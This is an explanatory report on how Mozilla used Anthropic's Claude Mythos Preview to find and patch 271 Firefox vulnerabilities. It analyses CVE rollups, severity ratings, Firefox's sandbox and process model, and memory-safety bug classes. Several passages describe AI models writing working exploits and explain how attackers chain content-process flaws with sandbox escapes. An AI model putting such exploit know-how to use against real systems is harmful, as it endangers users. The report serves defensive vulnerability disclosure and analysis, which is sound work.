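# The 271 Firefox vulnerabilities found with Claude Mythos Preview and how they were patched

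## What did Mozilla announce, and what background does it need?

On 21 April 2026 Mozilla, the organisation that develops the Firefox web browser, announced that its new release, Firefox 150, fixed 271 security vulnerabilities that an AI model had found. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could exploit. The model was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, made by the AI company Anthropic, and it found the flaws during Mozilla's first evaluation of it. Bobby Holley, the chief technology officer for Firefox, announced the fixes in Mozilla's blog post *The zero-days are numbered* (2026). A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about.

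At the time, Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and offered it to a small group of technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, so that they could search their own software for weaknesses first. This programme was called Project Glasswing. Mozilla got access separately, through a direct collaboration with Anthropic, according to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026).

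The 271 vulnerabilities were far more than Firefox's usual monthly count. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, which Mozilla published in May 2026, reports that Mozilla shipped fixes for roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month through 2025 and for 423, from all sources, in April 2026. Mozilla's engineers rated 180 of the 271 as high-severity. Holley wrote that a single bug of this kind in a well-defended program would have been a "red-alert" in 2025, and he described his team's first reaction as vertigo.

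### The earlier scan with Claude Opus 4.6

Mozilla and Anthropic had started working together a few months earlier, using an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues describe how the project began in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (2026). In late 2025, Anthropic's models were close to solving every task in CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether language models can reproduce known vulnerabilities. The researchers wanted a harder test, so they built one from old Firefox flaws, choosing Firefox because it is complex and among the best-tested open-source programs in the world. Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of these flaws, but some may have been in its training data, which made the result hard to interpret. The researchers therefore asked the model to find unreported flaws in the current version of Firefox.

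Anthropic began with Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs embedded in web pages. After twenty minutes the model reported a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed the flaw and reported it to Mozilla, along with a patch Claude had written. By then, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the engine. A Mozilla researcher contacted Anthropic and encouraged it to send everything in bulk, without checking each crash by hand. Over two weeks the model scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports.

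Twenty-two of the reports concerned security. Mozilla (2026) listed them on 24 February in Security Advisory 2026-13, the public notice of the flaws fixed in Firefox 148, and rated fourteen of them high, seven moderate and one low. Thirteen of the 22 are listed as use-after-free bugs. Nine concern the JavaScript engine, and the rest are in the code for audio, video, images, storage and page structure. The other 90 reports described bugs without a security impact. Mozilla wrote in *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* that some of the less severe findings overlapped with what its existing automated tests usually catch, but that the model had also found kinds of logic error those tests had missed.

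The published accounts differ a little on dates and counts. The Hacker News (2026) placed the two weeks of scanning in January, while Anthropic (2026) charted the 22 vulnerabilities under February and noted that they exceeded the total from all sources in any single month of 2025. This seems inconsistent with Mozilla's figure of 20 to 30 fixes a month. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic counted published identifiers and Mozilla counted individual bugs, which would produce different totals because Mozilla often files many bugs under one identifier.

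In the February work, Anthropic searched for vulnerabilities and reported them to Mozilla. Mozilla then built its own scanning system, initially around Opus 4.6, and put Mythos Preview into it after gaining access. Mozilla's staff ran the search that found the 271 vulnerabilities.

### The structure of Firefox

A browser downloads text, pictures and programs from strangers and immediately processes them on the user's computer. In Firefox, an engine called Gecko does most of this work. According to Mozilla's *Gecko*, the engine includes networking code, a parser for HTML (the language of web pages), a JavaScript engine, a layout engine that arranges the elements of a page, and the DOM, or document object model, through which a page's scripts read and change the page. All of these handle data that a website's owner controls, so an attacker could potentially reach a mistake in any of them.

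Firefox runs as a group of separate processes, each with its own memory. Mozilla's *Process Model* describes a parent process that runs the browser's own interface, manages the user's profile and starts the other processes. Web pages load in content processes, which are sandboxed, unlike the parent. A sandbox restricts what a process may do. According to Mozilla's *Security/Sandbox/Process model*, it is meant to keep an attacker who takes over a content process from reaching the rest of the system and its data. Firefox first moved web pages out of the parent process in 2016, into a single shared content process. Since 2021, each content process has loaded pages from only one site, which keeps a malicious site's code out of the memory that holds, say, a bank's page. Firefox does not allow web pages in the parent process and will crash rather than load one there.

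A content process can do very little on its own. When a page needs something outside the sandbox, its process sends a message to the parent process, which has more access and determines whether to carry out the request. This exchange is called inter-process communication, or IPC. The parent has to treat every message as untrusted, because if it mishandles one, a content process may be able to do things that its sandbox should prevent.

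The methods that make Firefox's JavaScript engine fast also make it risky. Mozilla's documentation for the engine, *SpiderMonkey*, describes how it runs a script in stages. The engine first translates the script into bytecode, a compact list of instructions, which an interpreter carries out slowly, one at a time. When a script runs often, a just-in-time (JIT) compiler turns it into machine code for the user's processor. The most heavily used scripts are compiled several times, with more aggressive optimization each time. The top-level compiler assumes that a script will keep receiving the same kinds of data. If a function has only ever added whole numbers, the compiler can produce code that does only that. When other data turns up, the engine should detect it and fall back to the slower method. If the compiler has wrongly removed a check, the fast code keeps running and treats one kind of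 data as another.

The same engine runs WebAssembly, a low-level code format for demanding web applications. The engine's garbage collector frees the memory of objects that nothing refers to any more. Other parts of Firefox also hold references to its objects, and if the collector does not track one of those references, it can free an object that is still in use.

Many of these mistakes are possible because much of Firefox is written in C++, which is fast but leaves the programmer responsible for using memory correctly. The compiler for Rust, a newer language whose early development Mozilla sponsored, rejects most code that would misuse memory. According to Open Hub, a site that analyses open-source projects, 25.0% of the lines in Firefox's source were C++, 11.9% were C, which has the same weakness, and 11.0% were Rust. Holley wrote that Mozilla could not stop everything to rewrite decades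 of C++, and that Rust would prevent only certain classes of flaw, though very common ones.

### Why an attacker usually needs several flaws

If a malicious page exploits a flaw in the JIT compiler, the attacker's code controls only the content process for that page's site, which is still sandboxed. To reach the user's files, the attacker needs a second flaw, a sandbox escape, which might be in the parent process or in the way it handles IPC messages. The operating system adds other obstacles, such as address space layout randomisation, which puts the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory so that an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know which address to target. Mozilla's engineers wrote that, for these reasons, real attackers generally have to chain several exploits together.

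At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025, two groups each took over a Firefox content process, but neither escaped the sandbox. In *Firefox Security Response to pwn2own 2025* (2025), Mozilla attributed this to recent changes in the sandbox's design, citing verbal confirmation. It still released fixed versions on the day of the second demonstration. A full attack needs both a content-process flaw and a sandbox escape, and someone else may already have the escape.

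In Anthropic's February work, Ben Asher and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the flaws it had found and asked it to write exploits that could read and write a file on the target machine. The model succeeded with two flaws in several hundred runs, which cost about $4,000. Those exploits worked only in a test environment from which the researchers had removed the sandbox. The researchers warned that this gap between finding flaws and exploiting them was unlikely to last long, and it has narrowed a good deal since. In November 2026 OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had written 948 working exploits that raise an attacker's privileges on Linux, as EconoTimes reported in *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Those exploits attack the kernel, the core of the operating system, and a kernel flaw is one possible way out of a browser's sandbox.

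Each of the 271 vulnerabilities was a possible step in a chain of exploits, but most would not have been enough on their own to compromise a user's computer.

### Memory errors, races and fuzzing

A memory safety bug is an error that lets a program read or write memory it should not, for example because it does not check that a requested location is valid.

Out-of-bounds access is the simplest case. If a program has a list of ten items and tries to access an eleventh, it gets whatever is next in memory. Gaynor's *Introduction to Memory Unsafety for VPs of Engineering* uses the example of a to-do list app in which the eleventh item of your ten-item list is the first item of a stranger's. Reading that item exposes the stranger's data, and changing it corrupts their list.

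A use-after-free occurs when one part of a program keeps using a piece of memory after the program has released it and another part has started using it. It is like a hotel guest who checks out but keeps a working key, and can walk in on the next guest. An attacker who can influence what is stored in the released memory may be able to feed the program false data or, in bad cases, take control of it.

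These errors account for a large share of serious vulnerabilities. Prossimo's *What is memory safety and why does it matter?* cites estimates of about 70% for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products over a decade, 90% for those in Android, and more than 80% for a set of zero-days that attackers had exploited.

A race condition is a flaw in which the result depends on which of two simultaneous activities finishes first. For example, two people who share a bank account might each withdraw the last £100 from different machines, because each machine checked the balance before the other had updated it. Firefox does many things at once, in many processes, so there are many places where races can occur. They are hard to reproduce because they happen only when the timing is exactly right. A race can also cause a use-after-free, when one activity releases memory that another is still reading.

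For years the main automated way to find such flaws has been fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs and watches for crashes. Mozilla has fuzzed Firefox extensively and still does. But some parts of the code are harder to fuzz than others, and Mozilla's announcement describes the resulting coverage as uneven. Skilled researchers find much of what fuzzers miss by reading the source code and reasoning about it, but this is slow, and few people can do it well. Holley argues that the new models can also find flaws by reasoning about source code.

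### CVEs, advisories and support releases

A CVE is a public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability, so that everyone discussing it knows they mean the same one. For example, CVE-2026-2763 is a use-after-free in the JavaScript engine that Anthropic's researchers reported in February. An advisory is a software maker's list of the flaws that a release fixes. Mozilla's advisory for Firefox 148 lists each CVE with a one-line description, the affected component, the reporter's name and a severity rating. Mozilla normally keeps the detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who are slow to update.

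One CVE can also cover many bugs. Mozilla used such rollup CVEs for bugs it had found internally. The last three entries in the Firefox 148 advisory, for example, have titles of the form "Memory safety bugs fixed in Firefox 148", with no count of the bugs in each. The 22 flaws from February came from Anthropic, so each got its own CVE. Mozilla found the 271 itself, so the Firefox 150 advisory does not have 271 entries. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) announced in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla has since dropped this practice and now publishes each internally found memory bug separately. They cautioned that CVE counts are a poor measure of security in any case, because software makers do not have to assign CVEs to flaws they discover themselves.

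An Extended Support Release, or ESR, is a branch of Firefox that gets security fixes but few new features. In February 2026 Mozilla was maintaining two, ESR 115 and ESR 140, alongside Firefox 148. One of the rollup CVEs that month covered bugs present in all three, which suggests that they had been in the code since at least version 115.

### Holley's two claims about the findings

In April, Holley said his team had come across no category or complexity of vulnerability that humans can find and Mythos Preview cannot. He called the model "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers. He also said that an elite human researcher could have found every bug the team had seen from the model.

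The first claim is about kinds of flaw, so it would still be true if the model missed many individual bugs. Holley based it on his team's long experience of analysing the work of leading researchers, and he did not describe a trial in which people and the model searched the same code. It is an expert judgement from people who were well placed to make one but were also representing their own product.

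The second claim is harder to test. Almost any flaw looks findable once someone has reported it clearly, and "could have found" doesn't specify how long the search would have taken. Holley expects the claim to hold up because Firefox's developers build it in modules so that people can reason about whether it works correctly. He thinks this limits how strange its bugs can be, so he rejects the prediction that future models will find wholly new forms of vulnerability that people cannot understand. In a footnote, he acknowledged the risk that AI-written code could make programs and their bugs too complicated for humans to follow.

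Together the two claims support Holley's argument that defenders can now win. When machines found fewer kinds of flaw than people did, an attacker could spend months of expert labour finding one bug that the defender's tools would miss. If machines can find everything that people can, the defender can find that bug too, with little effort. This only works if defenders search first and repair quickly, since easier discovery helps attackers just as much. It also depends on the flaws eventually running out, and Holley wrote that "the defects are finite".

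Firefox's vulnerabilities may be finite, but the April release did not come close to fixing them all. Mozilla's engineers said in May that they had not yet found all of the browser's latent bugs. In November OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more Firefox vulnerabilities, which Mozilla rated high-severity, according to EconoTimes. Some may be in code Mozilla wrote after April.

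## What does the number 271 count, and how much was published?

Mozilla's announcement and advisory for Firefox 150 did not seem to match. Holley announced 271 vulnerabilities, but the advisory Mozilla (2026) published the same day listed 41 CVEs, only three of which mentioned Claude.

Mozilla's engineers rated two-thirds of the 271 as high-severity, and three rollup CVEs cover all of them, along with some other bugs. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* wrongly took the gap to mean that many were probably low-severity or did not meet the threshold for a public CVE, for example because no attacker could exploit them. This was a sensible guess in April, when Mozilla had published almost nothing about the flaws.

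The 271 vulnerabilities are individual bugs, each with its own numbered report in Bugzilla, Mozilla's bug-tracking system. Mozilla checks new findings against known issues and removes duplicates, which reduces the risk of overcounting when one mistake in the code produces several reports.

### The three CVEs that credit Claude

The three entries that mention Claude are CVE-2026-6746, a use-after-free in the DOM and HTML code, and CVE-2026-6757 and CVE-2026-6758, both errors in Firefox's WebAssembly code. The advisory credits all three to the same seven people, including Ben Asher and Lucas, "using Claude from Anthropic".

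None of these bugs is among the 271. Mozilla explained in May that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had reported them a couple of months earlier. Each got its own CVE, as the 22 earlier flaws had. They seem to come from a continuation of Anthropic's February work with Opus 4.6, although the advisory does not identify the model.

Mozilla credits Claude only where Anthropic's staff ran it. When Mozilla's staff ran a Claude model, the results went into the rollups, which credit Mozilla's people. All three Firefox 150 rollups credit the Mozilla Fuzzing Team, along with Brian Grinstead and Christian Holler, two of the engineers who later described the scanning system in Mozilla's May post. Those entries don't mention AI. A search of the advisory for "Claude" would have found only three flaws, none of them among the 271 in the announcement.

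A credit to the Fuzzing Team also doesn't mean that fuzzing found the bug, because the credits name people and teams, not methods, and Mozilla built its AI scanning system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure.

### The 316 bugs in the rollups

The advisory describes each rollup in the same few sentences. Some of the bugs "showed evidence of memory corruption", and Mozilla presumes that with enough effort an attacker could have exploited some of them. The advisory doesn't give the number of bugs in each rollup, but each rollup's entry in the public CVE database has a Bugzilla link that contains the ID number of every bug in the group. Anyone can count the bugs from that link, even without permission to open the reports.

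In May, Mozilla itself published the bug totals for the three rollups, which were 154, 55 and 107. These add up to 316, which is 45 more than the 271 it had announced. The security team found the other 45 by fuzzing, reading code by hand, and running the AI scanning system with models other than Mythos Preview.

Mozilla has not marked which of the 316 bugs in the three lists are the 271. A bug picked at random from the lists has about an 86% chance of being one of them, so conclusions about the 271 drawn from the lists are slightly uncertain.

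Mozilla also pointed out that some browser makers do not create CVEs for bugs they find themselves. If one of them had found and fixed the same 271 bugs, its advisory might not have mentioned them.

### How the 271 fit into April's 423

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April's releases: the 271, another 41 that outsiders reported, and 111 more that its own staff found. It says the 111 split roughly into thirds, so about 37 bugs each:

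- bugs that Mythos Preview found but that Mozilla fixed in a release other than Firefox 150
- bugs that the same scanning system found with other models
- bugs that Mozilla found with other techniques, such as fuzzing

These figures exactly match the advisories and CVE records. Besides Firefox 150, Mozilla issued two smaller updates in April. For Firefox 149.0.2, Mozilla (2026) listed three rollups and two flaws reported by outside researchers. The record for the first rollup, Mozilla's *CVE-2026-5731* (2026), lists 28 bug numbers. Two databases that republish CVE records have the other two records. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-5734* (2026) lists nine bug numbers, and GCVE (2026) lists two for CVE-2026-5735.

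For Firefox 150.0.1, Mozilla (2026) listed one outside report and three rollups. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-7322* (2026) lists 19 bug numbers, and its *CVE-2026-7323* (2026) lists four. FreeBSD's *firefox -- Memory safety bugs* (2026), an entry in the operating system's vulnerability list, also lists four.

| Release | Date (2026) | Bugs in rollups | Flaws with their own CVE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
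| Firefox 149.0.2 | 7 April | 39 | 2 | 41 |
| Firefox 150 | 21 April | 316 | 38 | 354 |
| Firefox 150.0.1 | 28 April | 27 | 1 | 28 |
| All three | | 382 | 41 | 423 |

The 382 bugs in rollups are the 271 plus the 111. The 41 flaws with their own CVE are the ones Mozilla counts as external, including the three from Anthropic. By coincidence, the Firefox 150 advisory also had 41 CVEs at release, 38 for single flaws and three for the rollups.

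The table also lists 45 of the 111 under Firefox 150, 39 under 149.0.2 and 27 under 150.0.1. None of the 45 in Firefox 150 came from Mythos Preview, since any that did would be part of the 271. The 37 or so extra Mythos bugs must therefore all be in the two smaller updates, where they make up a little over half of the 66 rollup bugs. Adding them to the 271 gives about 308 bugs that Mythos Preview found and Mozilla fixed in April, or nearly three-quarters of the month's total. The 271 are therefore only the Mythos bugs fixed in Firefox 150, and the model had found more by then.

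April would have been a busy month even without the scanning system. About 37 bugs came from fuzzing and similar techniques and 41 from outsiders, for a total of about 78, compared with 20 to 30 a month from all sources in 2025. Mozilla said that outside reports had increased significantly over the previous few months and that other projects had seen the same. Some of those outsiders may have used AI too, but only Anthropic's entries in the Firefox 150 advisory credit AI.

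Mozilla also fixed some Mythos-found bugs in Firefox 150.0.2. The advisory for that release is dated 7 May, so those bugs are not in the 423 (Mozilla, 2026).

### Mozilla's swapped labels

In its May post, Mozilla mistakenly assigned 154 bugs to CVE-2026-6784 and 55 to CVE-2026-6785. The CVE records list 55 for the first and 154 for the second.

Mozilla's *Memory safety bugs fixed in Firefox ESR 115.35, Firefox ESR 140.10* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-6785, lists 154 bug numbers. FreeBSD's *Mozilla -- Memory safety bugs* (2026) preserves a copy of the list from 28 April for CVE-2026-6784, with 55 bug numbers. Mozilla's *Memory safety bugs fixed in Firefox ESR 140.10, Thunderbird ESR 140.10* (2026) lists 107 for CVE-2026-6786, the only CVE on which the post and the record agree.

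The swap does not change the total of 316, so it does not affect the 271 or the 423. It does change which versions of Firefox appear to have had the bugs. CVE-2026-6784 covers bugs in the main release alone, while CVE-2026-6785 covers bugs that were also in both older support branches. A reader who relied on the post would conclude that nearly half of the 316 bugs were missing from the older branches, when in fact nearly half were present in both.

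The list for CVE-2026-6784 has also become shorter since April. Its current record, Mozilla's *Memory safety bugs fixed in Firefox 150 and Thunderbird 150* (2026), has only 53 numbers, because Mozilla took out two bugs and gave each its own CVE:

- Bug 2029461 became CVE-2026-7321 on 28 April. Mozilla's *Sandbox escape due to incorrect boundary conditions in the WebRTC* (2026) places it in the networking code for WebRTC, which browsers use for video calls.
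- Bug 2029301 became CVE-2026-8091 on 7 May. Mozilla's *Incorrect boundary conditions in the Audio/Video* (2026) places it in the code that plays audio and video.

Mozilla probably separated the two bugs from the original rollup because of the Extended Support Release (ESR) branches. Both new records include fixes in ESR versions released after Firefox 150, and the original rollup did not cover any ESR version. Mozilla credits both bugs to its Fuzzing Team, but it also credits the rollups to that team, so either bug could be one of the 271.

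As a result, the Firefox 150 advisory now has 43 CVEs instead of 41, and its rollups contain 314 bugs instead of 316, but the number of bugs fixed is the same. Mozilla has revised other lists as well. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-8093* (2026) shows a Firefox 150.0.2 rollup with ten bugs in one version of the list and nine in another. Counts may therefore differ slightly depending on the date of the copy.

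### Bugs that people had reported before the scan

Bugzilla numbers bug reports in the order it receives them, so a bug's number roughly indicates when it was filed. Some bugs in the Firefox 150 rollups have numbers far too low to have come from the scan.

Mozilla's *Bug 1767194* dates from about 2022, and the list for CVE-2026-6784 includes two bugs with lower numbers, 1536243 and 1745382. Mozilla's *Bug 2015955* dates from February 2026, before Mozilla had built its own scanning system. Thirteen of the 316 bugs have lower numbers than that one, with nine in CVE-2026-6784, three in CVE-2026-6785 and one in CVE-2026-6786.

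Releases normally fix some old reports. Developers may have been unable to reproduce a bug at first, or may not have realised that it affected security. These thirteen are almost certainly among the 45 bugs outside the 271, which leaves the other 32 unidentified.

Most of the remaining numbers are close together. Of the 316 bugs, 294 have numbers between 2021788 and 2030370, a range of fewer than 9,000, and some are consecutive, such as 2024653 to 2024656. One would expect this from an automated system that produces findings in batches. But at least 23 of these 294 bugs cannot be part of the 271.

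A bug's number indicates when it was reported, which can be long after the mistake entered the code. Bug 2025977, for example, was reported in 2026, but Mozilla describes it as twenty years old.

### Why Mozilla opened twelve reports early

Firefox is open source, so an attacker can study a patch and try to work out what was wrong, even while Mozilla keeps the bug report private. Access to the report would make this much easier, because it usually explains the bug and may include a test case that triggers it.

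On 7 May, sixteen days after releasing Firefox 150, Mozilla made twelve bug reports public earlier than it usually would. It called this a "calculated decision", citing the extraordinary interest in the subject and the urgent need for action throughout the software industry. It hoped the reports would make its assessment of the models more credible and persuade other developers to start scanning their own code.

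Mozilla had good reason to expect that people would want evidence. A few months earlier, open-source projects had mostly known AI-generated bug reports as "unwanted slop". Plausible but wrong reports took almost no effort to produce, and maintainers needed a long time to reject them. Until May, outsiders who distrusted such reports had little besides Mozilla's word that these 271 were different.

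Mozilla tried to choose reports from a range of browser subsystems but acknowledged that the selection was "still somewhat arbitrary". It described the twelve as reports behind fixes it had recently shipped, a broader group than the 271. Mozilla did not say which release fixed each bug or which model found it.

### Where Mozilla fixed the twelve bugs

The CVE records identify the release for ten of the twelve bugs. Only four are in the Firefox 150 rollups. Another four are in the rollups for Firefox 149.0.2, released two weeks earlier.

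Two more of the twelve were fixed in Firefox 149, which Mozilla released on 24 March. Mozilla's *Memory safety bugs fixed in Firefox 149 and Thunderbird 149* (2026) lists six bugs, including bug 2022034, and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-4720* (2026) lists five, including bug 2022733. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-4721* (2026) lists another rollup of 16 bugs in that release, but none of the twelve is in it.

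| Bug | Subject | Release | Rollup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022034 | A number in an IPC message that the parent process mistakes for an object | Firefox 149 | CVE-2026-4729 |
| 2022733 | A race condition in the parent process, involving the WebTransport networking feature | Firefox 149 | CVE-2026-4720 |
| 2021894 | A race condition over IPC in IndexedDB, which stores data for websites | Firefox 149.0.2 | CVE-2026-5731 |
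| 2024437 | A 15-year-old bug in an HTML element that labels parts of a form | Firefox 149.0.2 | CVE-2026-5731 |
| 2026305 | An overflow in the layout of HTML tables | Firefox 149.0.2 | CVE-2026-5731 |
| 2023958 | A memory leak in the handling of replies from a DNS server | Firefox 149.0.2 | CVE-2026-5734 |
| 2024653 | A use-after-free in an HTML element for embedded content | Firefox 150 | CVE-2026-6785 |
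| 2025977 | A 20-year-old bug in XSLT, a language for transforming documents | Firefox 150 | CVE-2026-6785 |
| 2027298 | A use-after-free in the colour picker | Firefox 150 | CVE-2026-6785 |
| 2024918 | A wrong optimization of WebAssembly code by the JIT compiler | Firefox 150 | CVE-2026-6786 |
| 2023817 | A wallpaper image that the parent process decodes for an untrusted process | Not in these rollups | None |
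| 2029813 | A gap in RLBox, a sandbox for third-party code libraries | Not in these rollups | None |

The last two bugs are not in the rollups for Firefox 149, 149.0.2, 150 or 150.0.1. They are also missing from the two rollups for Firefox 150.0.2, which are CVE-2026-8093 and the 16 bugs in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-8092 (GCVE-0-2026-8092)* (2026). Mozilla may have decided that they did not need a CVE. That would make sense for the wallpaper bug, which is dangerous only if the image decoder has a separate, hypothetical flaw, and which does not fit easily under the heading "memory safety bugs". The RLBox bug's absence is harder to explain.

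### What the twelve can tell us about the 271

The 271 include only bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, so at most four of the twelve can be among them. Even those four may not be, because the same rollups also contain the 45 other bugs.

Mythos Preview may not have found all of the twelve either. Mozilla names four releases that fixed bugs the model found (149.0.2, 150, 150.0.1 and 150.0.2), and Firefox 149 is not one of them. Both of the opened reports from Firefox 149 describe possible sandbox escapes, which Mozilla asked Opus 4.6 to look for in its first small experiments. That older model probably found them. If so, a model that was already available to the public found some of the most intricate bugs in Mozilla's showcase.

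The gap matters most for sandbox escapes. Five of the twelve reports describe an escape from one of Firefox's sandboxes, or a step towards an escape, and none of those five is in a Firefox 150 rollup. The four reports that are in the rollups all concern code that handles web pages. So the opened reports include no known sandbox escape from the 271. The 271 may still have included some, since CVE-2026-7321, a sandbox escape, was in a Firefox 150 rollup until Mozilla gave it a separate entry.

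The twelve are also not a representative sample of the 271. Mozilla picked them for variety, so a part of the browser with fifty bugs and a part with two might each have one example. It also picked them to persuade people, which favors striking bugs over routine ones. They are good evidence that the scanning system could find difficult bugs in many parts of Firefox, but much weaker evidence of what a typical one of the 271 was like.

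### What is public about the rest

So Mozilla did not make the reports public in May for at least 267 of the 271. Up to two of these have a one-line description, depending on whether the bugs that Mozilla moved out of CVE-2026-6784 are among the 271. For the others, the CVE records contain little more than a bug number, the affected versions and the standard wording about memory corruption. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has added labels for the type of error, but it gave all three rollups the same ones: out-of-bounds reads, out-of-bounds writes and use-after-free. The labels apply to a whole rollup, so they don't show which bug had which type of error, or how many bugs there were of each type.

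It is unclear how many of these reports Mozilla has made public since. CVE records do not show whether the public can read a bug report. NVD's *CVE-2026-7321*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, marks the report behind that sandbox escape as requiring permission, but that was its status when the database's staff processed the entry. Mozilla did not set a date for releasing the rest. If it has kept to its usual delay of several months, many could be public by December 2026.

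## How severe were the flaws?

Mozilla's engineers rated 180 of the 271 flaws sec-high (about 66%), 80 sec-moderate (30%) and 11 sec-low (4%). They rated none sec-critical, the top rating.

Only 11 of the 271 flaws got the lowest rating, according to the figures Mozilla published in May. In April, SecurityWeek had guessed that many of the 271 were probably "lower-severity", based on the three CVEs credited to Claude. As late as 5 May, a commenter on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog pointed out that only one of those three had a high rating. But the three were not among the 271, so they were the wrong basis for the guess. The guess was still partly right if "lower-severity" includes sec-moderate, since that category would then cover a third of the flaws.

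Two other groups of Firefox flaws help show whether this mix is unusual: the 22 that Opus 4.6 found for Anthropic in February, and the 38 that had their own entries when Mozilla first published the Firefox 150 advisory. Nearly all of the 38 came from outside researchers working without Anthropic.

| Group | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview | 180 (66%) | 80 (30%) | 11 (4%) |
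| 22 flaws found with Opus 4.6 | 14 (64%) | 7 (32%) | 1 (5%) |
| 38 flaws with their own CVEs in Firefox 150 | 9 (24%) | 18 (47%) | 11 (29%) |

Mythos Preview found far more flaws than Opus 4.6 had, but the mix of severity ratings Mozilla gave them was almost the same. The flaws with their own CVEs were milder, probably because many were of a different kind, such as ways to bypass cookie protections or make the browser display something misleading. The 271 seem to be mostly memory safety bugs, which Mozilla rates high by default.

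### Mozilla's definitions

Mozilla uses the ratings to decide how urgently to fix a bug. Its May post defines them roughly as follows:

- Sec-high is for flaws that an attacker can trigger through normal user behaviour, such as visiting a web page.
- Sec-critical is for flaws that are technically no different from sec-high ones, but that someone has disclosed publicly or that attackers are known to be exploiting.
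- Sec-moderate is for flaws that would be sec-high, except that the victim has to do something unusual and complex.
- Sec-low is for bugs that are annoying but far from harming the user.

The full rating guide on Mozilla's wiki defines sec-moderate more broadly. It includes flaws that affect few users, and flaws that give an attacker information or a position to use alongside another flaw. If a memory error occurs only when the computer runs out of memory, Mozilla rates it no higher than sec-moderate unless someone can show how to trigger that condition precisely. The same cap applies to a race condition that crashes the browser unreliably, unless the attacker can keep retrying. Mozilla has not said how many of the 80 sec-moderate flaws fell into each category, so some may be memory corruption that is hard to trigger.

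The May post gives "a safe crash" as an example of a sec-low bug. But under the wiki guide, a safe crash that affects only a content process is not a security bug, so the 11 sec-low flaws presumably did something worse than crash a single page, such as forcing the user to restart the whole browser.

Mozilla told its developers that it was redefining the sec-critical rating because people had been assigning and interpreting it in contradictory ways. The new definition centers on "ongoing or immediate danger to users". It covers disclosed and exploited flaws, as well as flaws that are exceptionally easy to exploit or that could spread from one computer to another on their own.

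Under this definition, a flaw that Mozilla finds itself and keeps private until the fix is ready will rarely be sec-critical, however bad it is. Exceptions include CVE-2026-7322, a rollup in the next update that Mozilla rated critical. The two flaws that Mozilla (2026) rated critical in its July 2026 advisory for Firefox 152.0.6 are more typical of critical flaws, because exploit code for both was public, although Mozilla knew of no attacks.

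The lack of sec-critical flaws among the 271 also can't be compared directly with another browser's ratings. In its *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues*, Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, rates memory corruption in the main browser process as critical if a web page can trigger it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Mozilla would normally rate a newly discovered flaw of that kind sec-high.

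### How Mozilla rates a memory bug

Mozilla bases a sec-high rating on what happens when a test case triggers the bug in a version of Firefox built with AddressSanitizer, a tool for detecting memory errors. It generally doesn't build an exploit to find out how dangerous a bug is.

Memory errors are hard to diagnose without such a tool. A program that writes to memory it has already released may keep running normally, then crash much later when unrelated code tries to use the corrupted data. It is often unclear from the crash what went wrong or where.

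Mozilla's *Address Sanitizer* describes how the tool deals with this. When developers compile Firefox with AddressSanitizer, it adds a check to every read and write. It also replaces the standard functions that allocate and release memory, so that it can check whether each piece of memory is still in use. If the program reads past the end of a list or uses memory it has released, AddressSanitizer detects the error as it happens, rather than after it has caused a problem elsewhere.

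For a use-after-free, the report also shows where the program freed the memory, which Mozilla has called much more actionable than a simple record of the crash. AddressSanitizer's checks are too slow for everyday browsing but acceptable in testing. *AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012), the paper that introduced the tool, reported an average slowdown of 73%. The tool's documentation for Clang, a widely used C++ compiler, now gives a typical slowdown of twofold. By 2012 the tool had found more than 300 previously unknown bugs in Chromium.

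An AddressSanitizer report is strong evidence that a memory error is real, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could use it. To take over a process, an attacker typically has to control what ends up in the wrong piece of memory, and do so reliably on other people's computers, neither of which AddressSanitizer tests.

Mozilla's engineers deal with the uncertainty by treating any use-after-free or out-of-bounds error that AddressSanitizer reports as exploitable "with sufficient effort". They say that if they tried to exploit each bug, they might fail and wrongly dismiss one that a more skilled attacker could use. Writing exploits would also take time that they would rather spend finding and fixing more bugs.

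This policy is sensible for a browser maker, because leaving a dangerous bug in place is much worse than fixing a harmless one. With hundreds of bugs arriving within weeks, it would also have been hard to do anything else. But it means the figure of 180 counts flaws that Mozilla presumes someone could exploit. Nobody has published how many of them an attacker could actually have used.

The only related measurement is from Anthropic's February work, in which Opus 4.6 wrote working exploits for just two of the flaws it had found, with the sandbox removed. This shows that turning a triggered memory error into a working attack can take much more work. The other flaws may still have been exploitable, since a stronger model or a skilled person might have succeeded where Opus 4.6 failed.

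Some serious flaws never produce a memory error. Mozilla's guide also lists file theft and convincing fake web addresses as sec-high, and engineers have to judge those flaws in other ways.

### Why a sec-high flaw is rarely enough on its own

Mozilla rates each flaw separately, but an attacker usually needs both a flaw in a content process and a sandbox escape to compromise a user's computer. Either one can be rated sec-high on its own.

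Chromium's guidelines rate a chain of bugs as critical if it runs code outside the sandbox, but give the individual bugs in the chain lower ratings.

The 180 sec-high flaws therefore do not amount to 180 ways to take over a computer. Mozilla has not said how many were sandbox escapes, so it is impossible to work out how many complete attacks they would have allowed.

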